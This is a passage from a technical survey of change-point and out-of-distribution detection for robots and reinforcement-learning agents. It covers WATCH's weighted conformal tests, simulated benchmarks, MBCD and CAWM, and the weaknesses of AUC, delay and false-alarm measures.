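Suppose 90 of the 100 calibration residuals come from flat floor and 10 from ramps, and the robot now spends half its time on ramps. Each flat residual gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each ramp residual gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If a new residual of 1.8 is smaller than 2 of the flat residuals and 5 of the ramp ones, its p-value is about 7/100 = 0.07 without weights. Weighting raises it to about (2 × 0.56 + 5 × 5)/100 = 0.26, so the residual no longer looks unusual.

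The two monitors together give a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | quiet | mild covariate shift, which the weights can correct |
| alarm | alarm | covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| quiet | alarm | concept shift, which for an agent is dynamics shift |

When an input is so unlike the old ones that the calibration data can't narrow down the prediction at all, WATCH is designed to lower the p-value so that the alarm comes sooner.

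Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables of medical costs, bike rentals and superconducting materials, and on corrupted images. In the medical data, they simulated a shift towards younger, better-educated patients, which did not make the prediction intervals any less reliable. An ordinary conformal martingale raised needless alarms, while WATCH on average did not. They then simulated concept shifts by altering the outcomes for certain inputs. These are the average delays, in observations, with each method limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm:

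| Data | WATCH | Ordinary conformal martingale | Test of how often prediction intervals fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Reweighting therefore barely slowed detection. On mildly corrupted photographs, it reduced the average number of unnecessary alarms from 34.3 to 12.2, while missed alarms rose from 5.9 to 6.6. The evidence for the diagnoses is weaker because it consists of average curves for three kinds of shift in the medical data, which don't show how often a single run would give the right diagnosis.

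The diagnosis rule is also less suited to a robot than to medical records, because one patient's costs do not affect the next patient's age, but a robot's next state becomes its next input. When the motors weaken, the legs sag and the robot enters new states. The input monitor may then raise an alarm too, and the rule would wrongly attribute the change to an extreme covariate shift. The input monitor can also lose evidence, like the wine detector, as data from after a shift join its comparison set, a problem that *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes. It could then fail to raise an alarm during a real covariate shift, and the rule would wrongly attribute the change to the dynamics.

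An alarm from the main monitor can also mean that the weights are wrong. In a synthetic example from Prinster and colleagues, the same covariate shift caused an alarm when logistic regression estimated the weights and none when a neural network did. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that such a test can reject the joint assumption that the kernel is unchanged and the weights are correct, but can't show which part is false. The paper also warns that the test misses a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. With absolute residuals, for example, a model whose predictions go from one unit too low to one unit too high gets the same scores as before.

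### The correction to WATCH's theorem

In the fifth version of their paper, Prinster and colleagues corrected the main theorem behind WATCH. They had stated in earlier versions that correctly weighted p-values are independent and uniform for any distribution of the data. The counterexample has three binary observations. The first two are fair coin flips. The third is always 1 if the flips were 0 then 1, always 0 if they were 1 then 0, and another fair flip otherwise. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second p-value is below ½, the third averages 5/12 instead of ½. A gambler who bets on a small p-value at that point gains 8.3% on average even though the weights are exactly right, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

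The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which the next observation may depend on which values have occurred but not on their order. The researchers found the gap after using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory. They say their experiments are unaffected, because the hypothesis that WATCH tests already assumes independent observations. The corrected theorem does not cover a robot's transitions, which violate the condition because the next state depends on the latest one.

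The algorithm also departs from the theorem by comparing every new residual with the same fixed calibration set once reweighting starts. The p-values all depend on that set's peculiarities, so they are not independent. For the guarantee to hold, the calibration set must be large enough to match the true distribution of scores, or every reading must have a fresh set.

### A monitor that can decline to answer

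*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) proposes a monitor that can also report that old and new data are too different to compare. It trains two classifiers to guess whether a transition is old or recent. One receives only the state and action, and the other also receives the next state. If the next state doesn't improve the guesses, the monitor has no evidence that the dynamics have changed, even if the states and actions are very different from before.

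Oda measures how much information the state and action give about whether a transition is old or recent, and how much the next state adds. The total can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, the information needed to tell two equally likely options apart with certainty. If the state and action alone allow a guess that is 99% certain, they supply 0.64, and the next state can add at most 0.06. A small value for the next state is then weak evidence that the dynamics are unchanged. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), which sets out the theory, advises deferring the decision in such cases. Oda's monitor does so when the state and action supply more than 90% of log 2.

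In 40 simulated runs, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type correctly. With so few runs, the true error rate could be as high as 9%. But the monitor was slow, with delays of 500 to 1,650 observations, or 10 to 33 seconds at fifty readings a second. Oda's own implementation of WATCH detected strong changes after 34 to 51 observations, but it missed three of five weaker ones and raised false alarms in two of five unchanged streams at every threshold tried. Oda designed this benchmark, and its scoring does not count WATCH's adaptation to mild shifts as a success.

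Oda also measured the benefit of a correct diagnosis. After a real change in one set of streams, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. After a pure covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy by only 0.002.

### Wind, cameras and ice

Wind shows that the distinction depends on which variables count as part of the state. If the robot can't measure the wind w, the kernel it experiences is an average:

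P(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(w | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a, w), summed over wind conditions w.

Suppose wind blew during 10% of training and pushes the robot sideways by one standard deviation of the model's usual prediction error. The model learns the average effect, so residuals average −0.1 standard deviations in calm air and 0.9 in wind. If the wind blows all day, a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation raises an alarm after about 34 readings. The observed kernel has changed, although the laws of motion have not. If the robot had a wind gauge, the same event would be a covariate shift. Without one, its readings may not distinguish steady wind from a fault that pushes it sideways equally hard.

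If the designer can describe the effect of wind in advance, the detector can allow for it. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) studies how to detect a critical change quickly while ignoring a harmless one. It measures both false alarms and delay assuming the harmless change happens at the worst possible time. This approach doesn't suit disturbances that nobody anticipated.

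A changed camera raises a similar problem. If a knock tilts the robot's camera down by five degrees, the body moves as before, but a world model that predicts images makes large errors. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo et al., 2024) separates camera faults from new surroundings by monitoring the images with one martingale and the aircraft's position and heading errors with another. In a simulator of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, camera noise set off the image monitor after about 16 steps and the position and heading monitor after 26. A new airport set them off in the opposite order. The diagnosis depends on which alarm comes first, and it was right every time for these two shifts. When the brightness changed, a third monitor built to detect such changes came first in only 89% of runs.

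At the new airport, the squared error in the estimated position and heading rose from 0.17 to 0.77. Retraining reduced it to 0.23, but replacing the camera, the fix suggested by the wrong diagnosis, left it at 0.76. Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts do not fit neatly into the mathematical categories. Neither monitor tests the kernel itself.

Missing data can make it impossible to tell changed dynamics from an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the robot steps onto ice for the first time and its feet slide. Its feet may always have been liable to slide on ice, which the model never learned, or its rubber foot pads may have just worn smooth and would have gripped yesterday. Both explanations can give the same probabilities to everything the robot has recorded, so no method can separate them from those records alone. Reweighting the calibration data doesn't help, because the robot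 has no readings on ice to reweight. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the method requires every new input to have had a positive probability in the calibration data.

The robot can slow down or stop before it knows the cause, since its predictions on ice are unreliable under either explanation. Hindy and colleagues likewise separate an immediate fallback from slower responses such as retraining. To narrow down the cause, the robot can return to a flat floor, if that is safe, and repeat a push that the model used to predict well. If its motors have lost half their strength, a few hard pushes there should reveal it. Normal residuals would make a motor fault unlikely, but they would not rule out worn pads, which might still grip a dry floor.

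## Simulated benchmarks that score detectors alone

In the usual simulated benchmark, researchers train an agent in an unchanged environment, freeze its policy, change the environment at a known step and score the detector. The agent keeps following the same policy even when the detector raises an alarm, so these experiments measure how good the alarms are, but not how much harm they would prevent.

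### An early benchmark

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a benchmark from seven standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running on four legs. At a random step in each test run, they introduced one of eight changes. Four affected the sensors: added noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and noise that grew with time. The other four affected the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or motors. Danesh and Fern left out changes that made the agent fall or crash almost at once, since such failures are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning. The remaining changes still reduced performance. For example, the average reward of a two-legged walker fell from 2,241 to between 1,372 and 1,513 under the four dynamics changes.

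Their best detector uses a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which has a memory and predicts each sensor reading from all the earlier ones. It produces random samples from the range of likely values rather than a single guess. Five such networks produce eight samples each. The score is the average distance between these 40 samples and the actual reading, and CUSUM adds up the scores. The networks don't receive the agent's actions, so they model how the agent and its environment usually behave together, not the transition kernel.

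Researchers often summarise such scores with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the change is higher than one from before it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The RIQN detector had an AUC of at least 0.98 for sensor faults in six of the seven tasks, and between 0.78 and 0.87 for dynamics changes.

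The RIQN detector took an average of 2.6 to 6.7 steps to detect a dynamics change, but it also raised an alarm on 7% to 16% of the steps before the change. An alarm that sounded at random on one step in ten would take about ten steps, on average, to follow a change. The RIQN detector was 1.5 to 5.5 times as fast as a random alarm with the same false-alarm rate. Danesh and Fern concluded that false-alarm rates needed to fall by orders of magnitude. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved the AUC for slowly growing sensor noise, but it lengthened the delay and did not reduce false alarms.

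### A detector with no threshold to tune

Zollicoffer and colleagues wanted a detector without a tuned threshold, because tuning one requires some idea of the changes to come. They built it on DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images. DreamerV2 keeps a memory h of what the agent has seen and done, and describes the present state with discrete variables z. At every step it estimates z twice, first from h alone and then from h and the new image x. The KL divergence between the two estimates measures how much the image changed the model's estimate, which Zollicoffer and colleagues call surprise.

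To decide how much surprise is too much, the detector makes two further estimates with the memory replaced by zeros, written h₀. It raises an alarm when

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)].

The left side is the surprise, and the right side is how much the image improves the estimate of a model without memory. In a familiar environment, memory already predicts most of what the image shows, so the left side is smaller.

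In one test, a door stops opening even though the agent has the key. Suppose z recorded only whether the door is open. From memory, the model might give a 95% probability that the door is now open, and the image then raises the probability that it is closed to 99%. The surprise is 2.9. Without memory, the model might start at 50%, and the image alone might raise the probability that the door is closed to 95%. This makes the right side 0.6, which is less than the surprise, so the detector raises an alarm. If the door opens as expected, the surprise is 0.02 and there is no alarm.

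The rule tests each step separately, so small errors do not add up as they do in CUSUM. The designer also cannot trade a longer delay for fewer false alarms, and no theorem limits the false alarms. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the bound a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee, and note that the properties of KL divergence allow violations even when nothing has changed.

### Obvious changes and a stiffer joint

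The researchers tested this KL bound in MiniGrid, which is a small grid world, in four Atari games, and on four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. These are some of the results:

| Environment | Change | Average delay (steps) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | movement actions reversed | 0.01 or less | 0.99 |
| Freeway (Atari) | cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
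| Boxing (Atari) | one of the agent's arms disabled | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Seaquest (Atari) | gravity slowly increases | 45.8 | 0.95 |
| Walker | friction greatly increased | 5.9 | 0.99 or more |
| Quadruped | shins lengthened | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Quadruped | joint damping increased | 89.8 | 0.512 |
| Quadruped | joint damping increased more | 112.9 | 0.507 |

The detector is excellent when a change makes the next image plainly wrong, but its scores hardly differed from normal when the damping in the quadruped's joints changed. The larger damping change even took longer to detect than the smaller one. Damping resists a joint's movement, so a more heavily damped leg responds more sluggishly to the same command, as it would with a weakened motor. This kind of fault matters most for a walking robot. However, these detectors worked from images, in which a slightly slow leg is hard to see. A detector that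 reads the joint angles directly might do much better.

The near-zero delays also depend on when timing starts. Zollicoffer and colleagues start timing when the change first becomes observable, such as when the agent tries the broken door, so a robot that never uses a repaired lift would have no measured delay. The lengthened shins were present from the first step of each episode, when DreamerV2's surprise tends to be high even in an unchanged environment because its memory is still empty. This may have shortened the delay.

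### What a false-positive rate of 0.01 means

Zollicoffer and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.01 or less for the KL bound in every environment, but they don't say whether it is a share of steps or of episodes. They recorded alarms at every time step in the changed environments, so a share of steps is the more natural reading.

Under that interpretation, a rate of 0.01 means that one step in 100 has a false alarm, on average. If the false alarms are independent, one occurs every 2 seconds at fifty readings a second, or every 10 seconds at ten readings a second. One false alarm a day at ten readings a second would require a rate of about 0.0000012, which is 8,640 times lower. If the rate is instead the share of episodes with a false alarm, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, there is one false alarm every 100,000 steps, or one every little under three hours at ten readings a second.

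A false alarm every 100 steps would also explain the damping results. A detector that did not respond to the damping at all would raise an alarm about 100 steps after the change, and the measured delays were 90 and 113 steps. The true false-alarm rate may be well below 0.01 per step, in which case false alarms alone would produce longer delays, but an AUC of 0.51 gives little reason to think the detector responded to the damping.

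The results for RIQN, which the same researchers tested for comparison, fit the per-step reading less well. Its false-positive rate in Boxing was 0.17, so if false alarms were independent, one would come about every six steps. Yet its average delay was 348 steps after the loss of an arm and 509 after the two boxers swapped appearance. So its false alarms must come in long bursts, unless the rate is the share of episodes with a false alarm.

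Longer tests would help more than a clearer definition would. Zollicoffer and colleagues ran 50,000 steps in each changed environment. Even if a test of that length in an unchanged environment produced no false alarms, it would show with 95% confidence only that the mean time to false alarm exceeds about 17,000 steps, or 28 minutes at ten readings a second.

### Monitoring the rewards of a team

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tests detectors that monitor only the total reward of each episode. One agent sees a goal colour and sends a message to a second agent, which has to move to the landmark of that colour. Unlike the frozen agents above, these two keep training. After 20,000 episodes, either the landmarks' colours or the rewarded target changed. Each movement still had the same effect, so the study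 tests reward monitoring more than detection of a dynamics shift.

The proposed detector smooths the rewards over eight episodes, calculates how much the smoothed value is fluctuating, and compares recent fluctuations with earlier ones. A simpler version skips the fluctuations and compares the smoothed rewards themselves. The averages come from three runs for each change:

| Change | Detector | Delay (episodes) | False alarms before the change |
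|---|---|---|---|
| rewarded target | proposed | 251 | 10.7 |
| rewarded target | simpler | 104 | 298 |
| landmark colours | proposed | 262 | 8.3 |
| landmark colours | simpler | 52 | 300 |

The simpler version had a shorter delay, but it raised 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67, so it would have raised an alarm about as soon if nothing had changed. Its alarm rate was also nearly the same after the change as before. The proposed detector's false alarms were about 1,900 to 2,400 episodes apart, so its delay of around 250 episodes is probably a real response to the change. That delay depends heavily on the detector's two smoothing settings. For the colour change, other values gave average delays of between 142 and 1,100 episodes, and one value gave no detections.

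### Two benchmarks from 2026

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine changes to LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) had the best average AUC, 0.874, but was also the slowest, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. PEDM uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among its sampled predictions. It was slow because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data.

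With every change in the spacecraft's state more than doubled, PEDM had an AUC of 0.93 and a delay of 297 steps. A detector based on summary statistics of recent observations had an AUC of 0.90 and a delay of 27 steps. The two used different kinds of threshold, so some of the difference in delay may come from one allowing more false alarms than the other.

The same three researchers removed most of this problem in a larger study. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested fifteen detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. They set almost every threshold so that about 5% of normal steps would raise an alarm. Some of the results were:

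| Detector | What it scores | AUC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | predictions of the next state and of the previous one | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| Forward error | one network's error in predicting the next state | 0.911 | 11.8 |
| PEDM | smallest error among several networks' samples | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| Time-series features | statistics of recent observations | 0.898 | 38.9 |
| CUSUM | each state variable's distance from its usual average | 0.740 | 182.5 |

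PEDM was now one of the fastest detectors. ACTI, the researchers' own method, compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous state. A version that only predicts the next state had about the same AUC and raised its alarm 2.2 steps sooner, so the researchers recommend it. This version is close to an ordinary detector of world-model residuals, except that it compares each score with the normal scores at the same step of an episode and averages the last 20 results. In tests of ACTI on medium-sized changes, averaging raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. A robot that runs continuously could use the averaging but not the step-by-step comparison, because its operation isn't divided into episodes.

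The poor result for CUSUM is weak evidence about the CUSUM of quickest-detection theory, because this version adds up unusual states instead of residuals. The result does show a flaw in matching detectors by the share of steps with an alarm. Independent alarms on 5% of steps would give a delay of about 20 steps by chance, yet this detector took 182. Its false alarms must come in long runs, since a sum that has risen takes time to fall. A false alarm that lasts 50 steps counts the same as fifty that last one step each, but a robot that stops at the first alarm would stop far less often if its false alarms came in long runs. Matching detectors by mean time to false alarm would avoid this problem.

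### How each measure can mislead

AUC measures how well single scores separate normal steps from changed ones, not how well a detector uses those scores. If a fault shifts normally distributed residuals by two standard deviations, the AUC of a single residual is 0.92 whether the detector applies a threshold to single residuals or uses CUSUM, although CUSUM can be about a hundred times faster at the same false-alarm rate. A detector can also be useful when the AUC is low. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations has an AUC of only 0.56, but CUSUM can detect it in about a minute at ten readings a second and one false alarm a day. For an AUC of 0.51, as in the damping test, the same calculation gives about 15 minutes.

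The AUC may also measure something other than the alarm rule. Zollicoffer and colleagues calculated the KL bound's AUC from the surprise alone, without the right side of the inequality that decides when to raise an alarm.

Scores that drift during an episode can also inflate the AUC. In LunarLander, one detector had an AUC of 0.81 on runs in which nothing changed, because its scores were higher late in an episode than early on. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score after a change with the score at the same step of an unchanged twin run. This can change a conclusion. Giving the detector the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no twins, but the gain was 0.01 in the full study, which used twins and ten policies per task.

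Zollicoffer and colleagues used accuracy in the fake-goal experiment, but accuracy depends on how much of the data comes from after the change. In the LunarLander benchmark, two thirds of each run follows the change, so a detector that always signals an alarm would be 67% accurate. If a real robot had one fault in a thousand hours, a detector that never signals an alarm would be almost perfectly accurate. A late alarm also barely lowers accuracy, even when the delay matters for safety. If a change comes halfway through a run of 10,000 time steps and the alarm is 100 time steps late, the detector is 99% accurate, but at fifty time steps a second the robot has been walking with a fault for two seconds.

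Average delay means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that raises alarms constantly has no delay. The average also depends on how researchers treat missed changes. Mittag and colleagues count a miss as the full 334 steps left in the LunarLander episode, so longer episodes would make the same detector look slower. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva exclude misses from the average and report the number of runs with a detection alongside it. Even a carefully calculated average can hide misses. In the LunarLander benchmark, a detector that responds at once in four runs out of five and never in the fifth has the same average delay as one that always takes 67 steps, but only the first is useful if the robot falls after 20 steps.

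### How the choice of changes affects the ranking

Researchers can make the same detector look weak or strong by choosing the size of a change. In LunarLander, PEDM's AUC was 0.61 when they enlarged each change of state by 15% and 0.93 when they enlarged it by 120%. The size can also change how detectors rank. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, found that their detector DEXTER, which looks for unusual patterns in a window of observations, generally beat PEDM on minor changes and lost to it on severe ones. In the fifteen-detector study, however, PEDM beat DEXTER even on the weakest changes, by 0.83 to 0.78, so "minor" evidently means different things in different benchmarks.

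The kind of change matters at least as much. The fifteen-detector ranking uses only the four changes that Mittag and colleagues could scale reliably in all six tasks. Three of them alter the recorded observations after the run has finished, so the ranking mostly measures how well detectors notice faulty sensors. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, affects what the agent does to its environment. The researchers left out uniform scaling of the dynamics partly because large versions made the simulations of three of the robots numerically unstable. Where they could still test changes to the dynamics, the results were often worse. On LunarLander, ACTI's AUC was 0.93 for the four ranked changes, 0.81 for scaled dynamics and 0.72 for dynamics that changed gradually, where PEDM scored slightly higher.

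Some precautions reduce the risk that researchers pick changes to suit their own detector. Mittag and colleagues fixed the sizes in the larger study before running any detector. Zollicoffer and colleagues designed the KL bound before choosing Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, and they tuned the rival methods for each environment. Even with these precautions, a ranking may not hold for other changes. RIQN took fewer than seven steps on average to detect the dynamics changes that Danesh and Fern designed, but more than 500 to detect one of the changes in Boxing.

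## Simulated agents that detect a change and then adapt

When an agent acts on its own alarms, researchers can measure how much reward it recovers after a change. That reward depends on the agent's response as well as its detector, so a high reward doesn't prove that the alarms were good. Of the two systems examined most closely here, MBCD (2021) switches to another world model and policy after an alarm, while Changepoint-Aware World Models (2026) keeps its model and discards old data.

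### A library of models

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) introduced MBCD (model-based RL context detection). A context is one combination of dynamics and rewards, such as normal running or running with a disabled joint. MBCD keeps a separate world model and policy for each context it has identified.

Each world model is an ensemble of five neural networks that each predict the next state and the reward. MBCD merges their predictions into one normal distribution. The variance of this distribution is the average of the five predicted variances plus the variance of the five predicted means, so it is larger where the networks disagree. They usually disagree most where they have little data.

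Every stored context k has its own CUSUM:

W_k ← max(0, W_k + log( p_k / p_current )),

where p_k is the density that context k's model gives to the latest transition and reward. If a joint fails in the same way as before, the model from the earlier failure predicts better than the current one, and its sum climbs. Once any sum exceeds a threshold h, MBCD switches to the context with the largest sum and resets them all to zero.

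A context that the agent has never met has no model, so MBCD uses an artificial alternative. This is a normal distribution with the current model's spread, but centred δ standard deviations away from whatever the agent has just observed. If the model predicts d values and x₁ to x_d are their standardised residuals, the increment works out as

L_new = ½(x₁² + … + x_d² − dδ²).

The "new context" sum therefore rises only while the root-mean-square residual exceeds δ, which Alegre and colleagues set to 2 for their simulated robot. If this sum crosses the threshold first, MBCD creates a new ensemble and starts the new policy as a copy of the last one. MBCD doesn't test for changes during a warm-up period, while the new ensemble's networks still disagree strongly, so it can't detect a second change that comes soon after the first.

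### A false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴³

With exact models, a CUSUM threshold of h keeps the false-alarm rate below e^−h per step. Alegre and colleagues used h = 100 for the robot, which gives a rate of about 10⁻⁴³, or one false alarm in about 6 × 10³³ years at fifty steps a second.

The guarantee does not strictly cover the new-context sum, because its alternative distribution changes with each observation and the likelihood ratio has an infinite average before the change, as in a GLR test. This makes little difference if the residuals are exactly normal. The false-alarm rate is then roughly e^(−θh), where θ is the positive number for which e^(θL) averages 1. For the new-context sum with δ = 2, θ is 0.98, compared with 1 for a true likelihood ratio.

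Errors in the model matter far more. Suppose the residuals are independent and normal, but s times as large as the model predicts. Then θ solves −log(1 − θs²) = 4θ, which gives these rates:

| Actual size of errors, relative to prediction | Approximate false-alarm rate per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1.2 | 10⁻²⁸ |
| 1.5 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.8 | 10⁻⁵ |
| more than 2 | the sum climbs steadily |

A neural network can easily underestimate its errors by a factor of two in states it has rarely seen, and a learning agent keeps entering such states. The threshold for the second test environment, a simple maze, also suggests that the nominal rate meant little in practice. Alegre and colleagues set h to 1,000 there, which gives a nominal rate of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. No application needs so low a rate, so they probably chose the higher threshold to absorb model error.

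They report that the sums crossed the threshold only a few steps after each change, and take this as confirmation of the theory's minimum delay. The short delays mainly show that the changes were enormous. Reaching 100 in five steps takes 20 units of evidence per step, whereas a hard push with a half-strength motor gives 2. A change that affected only one residual would have to shift it by 6.3 standard deviations to supply 20 units. The robot's model predicts 18 values, and the new-context sum gains 20 per step if the residuals across all 18 are typically 2.5 times their expected size. Some of the joint faults, which reversed a motor's torque or disabled it, could well produce residuals that large. A weaker fault might never be detected, because a fault that affects only one of the 18 values must shift it by more than 7.3 standard deviations before the new-context sum starts to rise.

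### What MBCD gained, and the wind it missed

Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah, a flat, two-legged simulated robot with six motorised joints. They switched it between normal running, a joint malfunction, a headwind and a new target speed. They compared MBCD with two methods that do not detect changes. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) trains one world model and one policy on all the data it collects, and soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy without a world model.

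MBCD did about as well as MBPO when the robot first encountered each of the first three contexts. It pulled ahead from about step 160,000, when familiar contexts began to return and it could reuse the right policy at once. In another test, which began after training, the context changed every 25 steps. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an oracle that already had the best policies and knew every change-point. These are good results for reusing old solutions, but they are weaker evidence about new faults, because a detector can't provide a policy that the agent hasn't learned yet.

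MBCD never separated the wind from normal running and used one model for both. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind hardly changed the transitions, so the robot lost little reward in the long run. Using one model is reasonable if the aim is reward, but MBCD still failed to detect one of the dynamics shifts in its own demonstration. *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) later tested MBCD on the same kinds of change, without its simulated training data, and found that it gave similar tasks the same label and that this did lower its reward.

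Two more independent tests used less tidy changes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) simulated a group of web servers under loads recorded from a real company. The agent decided how long to wait before sending a slow request to a second server. With its default settings, MBCD launched hundreds of models. Even after the researchers retuned it to launch only a few, it did no better than a single-policy agent when the load drifted smoothly. When the load changed abruptly and often, MBCD launched new models at random, because it needs each context to last for some minimum time.

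*Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2023) reports the other test, which used pendulums and simulated robots in changing wind. The researchers tried six sensitivity settings, from 10 to a million, on one pendulum task and kept the best. On the other tasks, MBCD still created new policies indefinitely, so they capped the number at seven. In some experiments it created from three to seven policies, depending only on the random seed.

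The agents in that test could observe recent wind, so a change in the wind was largely a covariate shift, which MBCD cannot distinguish from a dynamics shift.

### Forgetting old data after an alarm

Changepoint-Aware World Models (CAWM) uses DreamerV3, the successor to the DreamerV2 world model, and needs no library. DreamerV3 keeps training on past transitions sampled from a replay buffer, most of which is out of date after a dynamics shift. When CAWM raises an alarm, it limits the buffer, which holds about 150,000 transitions, to the newest 10,000. New data then replace the remaining old data over roughly the next 10,000 frames. A frame is one simulator step, and the agent chooses an action every second frame. CAWM keeps the policy and the encoder, which turns sensor readings into the model's internal state.

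Yang compared this with two other responses on the simulated walker. Passive retraining carries on with the full buffer. "Respawning" replaces the part of the world model that predicts transitions with an untrained one, but keeps the encoder and policy. It imitates MBCD's response to a new context without MBCD's ensembles or stored models. All the runs began from the same trained agent. The figures are average returns, meaning total reward per episode, over three runs:

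| Change | Frames after the change | Passive | Respawned model | CAWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| motors at half strength | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| motors at half strength | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Forgetting did much better than passive retraining, especially in the later period. It beat respawning mostly early on, while the untrained model was learning from scratch. Yang treats the later results as a tie. None of the agents recovered fully. After 90 episodes, CAWM had regained only about half of a healthy walker's return of about 900.

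In all the runs in the table, Yang triggered the response at the true change-point to measure the response by itself, so the results don't show how well the detector works. The detector triggered the response in only three further runs, all with doubled gravity. It raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarm before it. The later return was about 203 higher than with passive retraining, the same margin as with perfect timing. A delay of up to 1,000 frames makes little difference to an average over the following 90,000, but for a robot running at fifty frames a second, these delays would last 4 to 20 seconds. Yang reports no run in which the detector had to find the weakened motors.

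### How weak the evidence on false alarms is

CAWM's detector monitors a loss that DreamerV3 already calculates during training, essentially the same measure of surprise that Zollicoffer and colleagues used with DreamerV2. Every 100 frames the detector takes one value of this loss and standardises it:

z = (loss − recent mean) / recent standard deviation.

The recent mean and standard deviation come from a rolling baseline of 100 values, which ends five values before the present. The statistic is then

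S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5),

with an alarm when S exceeds 8. An alarm after 200 frames means that two values were enough, so z must have averaged more than 4.5. An alarm after 1,000 frames requires an average of only about 1.3. The loss comes from training samples that include old data as well as new, which probably adds to the delay. Yang also tried a measure of surprise on new transitions alone, but found it too weak and noisy.

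If the values of z were independent and normal, this would be a CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation with a threshold of 8. The Brownian approximation then gives a false alarm about every 19,000 values, or 1.9 million frames. The real false alarm rate is probably higher, because the detector smooths the loss, which makes neighbouring values similar, and estimates the baseline from only 100 values.

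The three closed-loop runs had no false alarms, but they don't establish that false alarms are rare. If they followed the same schedule as the others, the change came after 40,000 frames, and the detector could not raise an alarm in the first 6,000. That leaves about 102,000 frames across the three runs in which a false alarm was possible. If false alarms come at random with an average gap of M frames, the probability of seeing none is e^(−102,000/M). This falls below 5% only when M is less than about 34,000, so the runs show with 95% confidence only that the mean time to a false alarm is more than about 34,000 frames, or 11 minutes at fifty frames a second. At that confidence level, the chance of a false alarm in each run could still be as high as 63%. The runs also started from the same trained agent, so they may support even less than this.

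### What a rolling baseline misses

Yang chose a rolling baseline because the loss also drifts while the agent learns, and with a fixed baseline that drift would register as a change. But the rolling baseline can't separate drift caused by learning from drift caused by wear.

Suppose a motor wears out so slowly that the loss rises by 0.1 standard deviations every 10,000 frames. With a fixed baseline, z would average 10 after a million frames, and the alarm would have come within roughly the first 60,000. The mean of the rolling baseline, however, is only about 55 values, or 5,500 frames, behind the present. The loss rises by 0.055 standard deviations in that time, so z averages 0.055 no matter how worn the motor is. CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from each value, so the sum keeps drifting down. By the Brownian approximation, the average time to an alarm is nearly 900,000 frames, compared with 1.9 million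 for a healthy motor, and such an alarm would be mostly due to chance.

If the loss rises by r standard deviations per value, z averages about 55r, or slightly less because the trend also widens the baseline's spread. The sum starts to climb on average only if r exceeds about 0.009, or nearly one standard deviation every 10,000 frames.

The baseline can also absorb a small abrupt change. As values from after the change enter the window, its mean rises toward them, and after about 105 values the shift no longer appears in z. If the jump is less than about 0.8 standard deviations, the shift disappears before the sum can reach 8 without help from noise. A fixed baseline would eventually reveal any lasting jump of more than 0.5. A designer could run both, taking the fixed baseline from a period when the robot was known to be healthy, but would then have to keep the agent's own learning from triggering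 the fixed baseline's alarm.

### Adapting without an alarm

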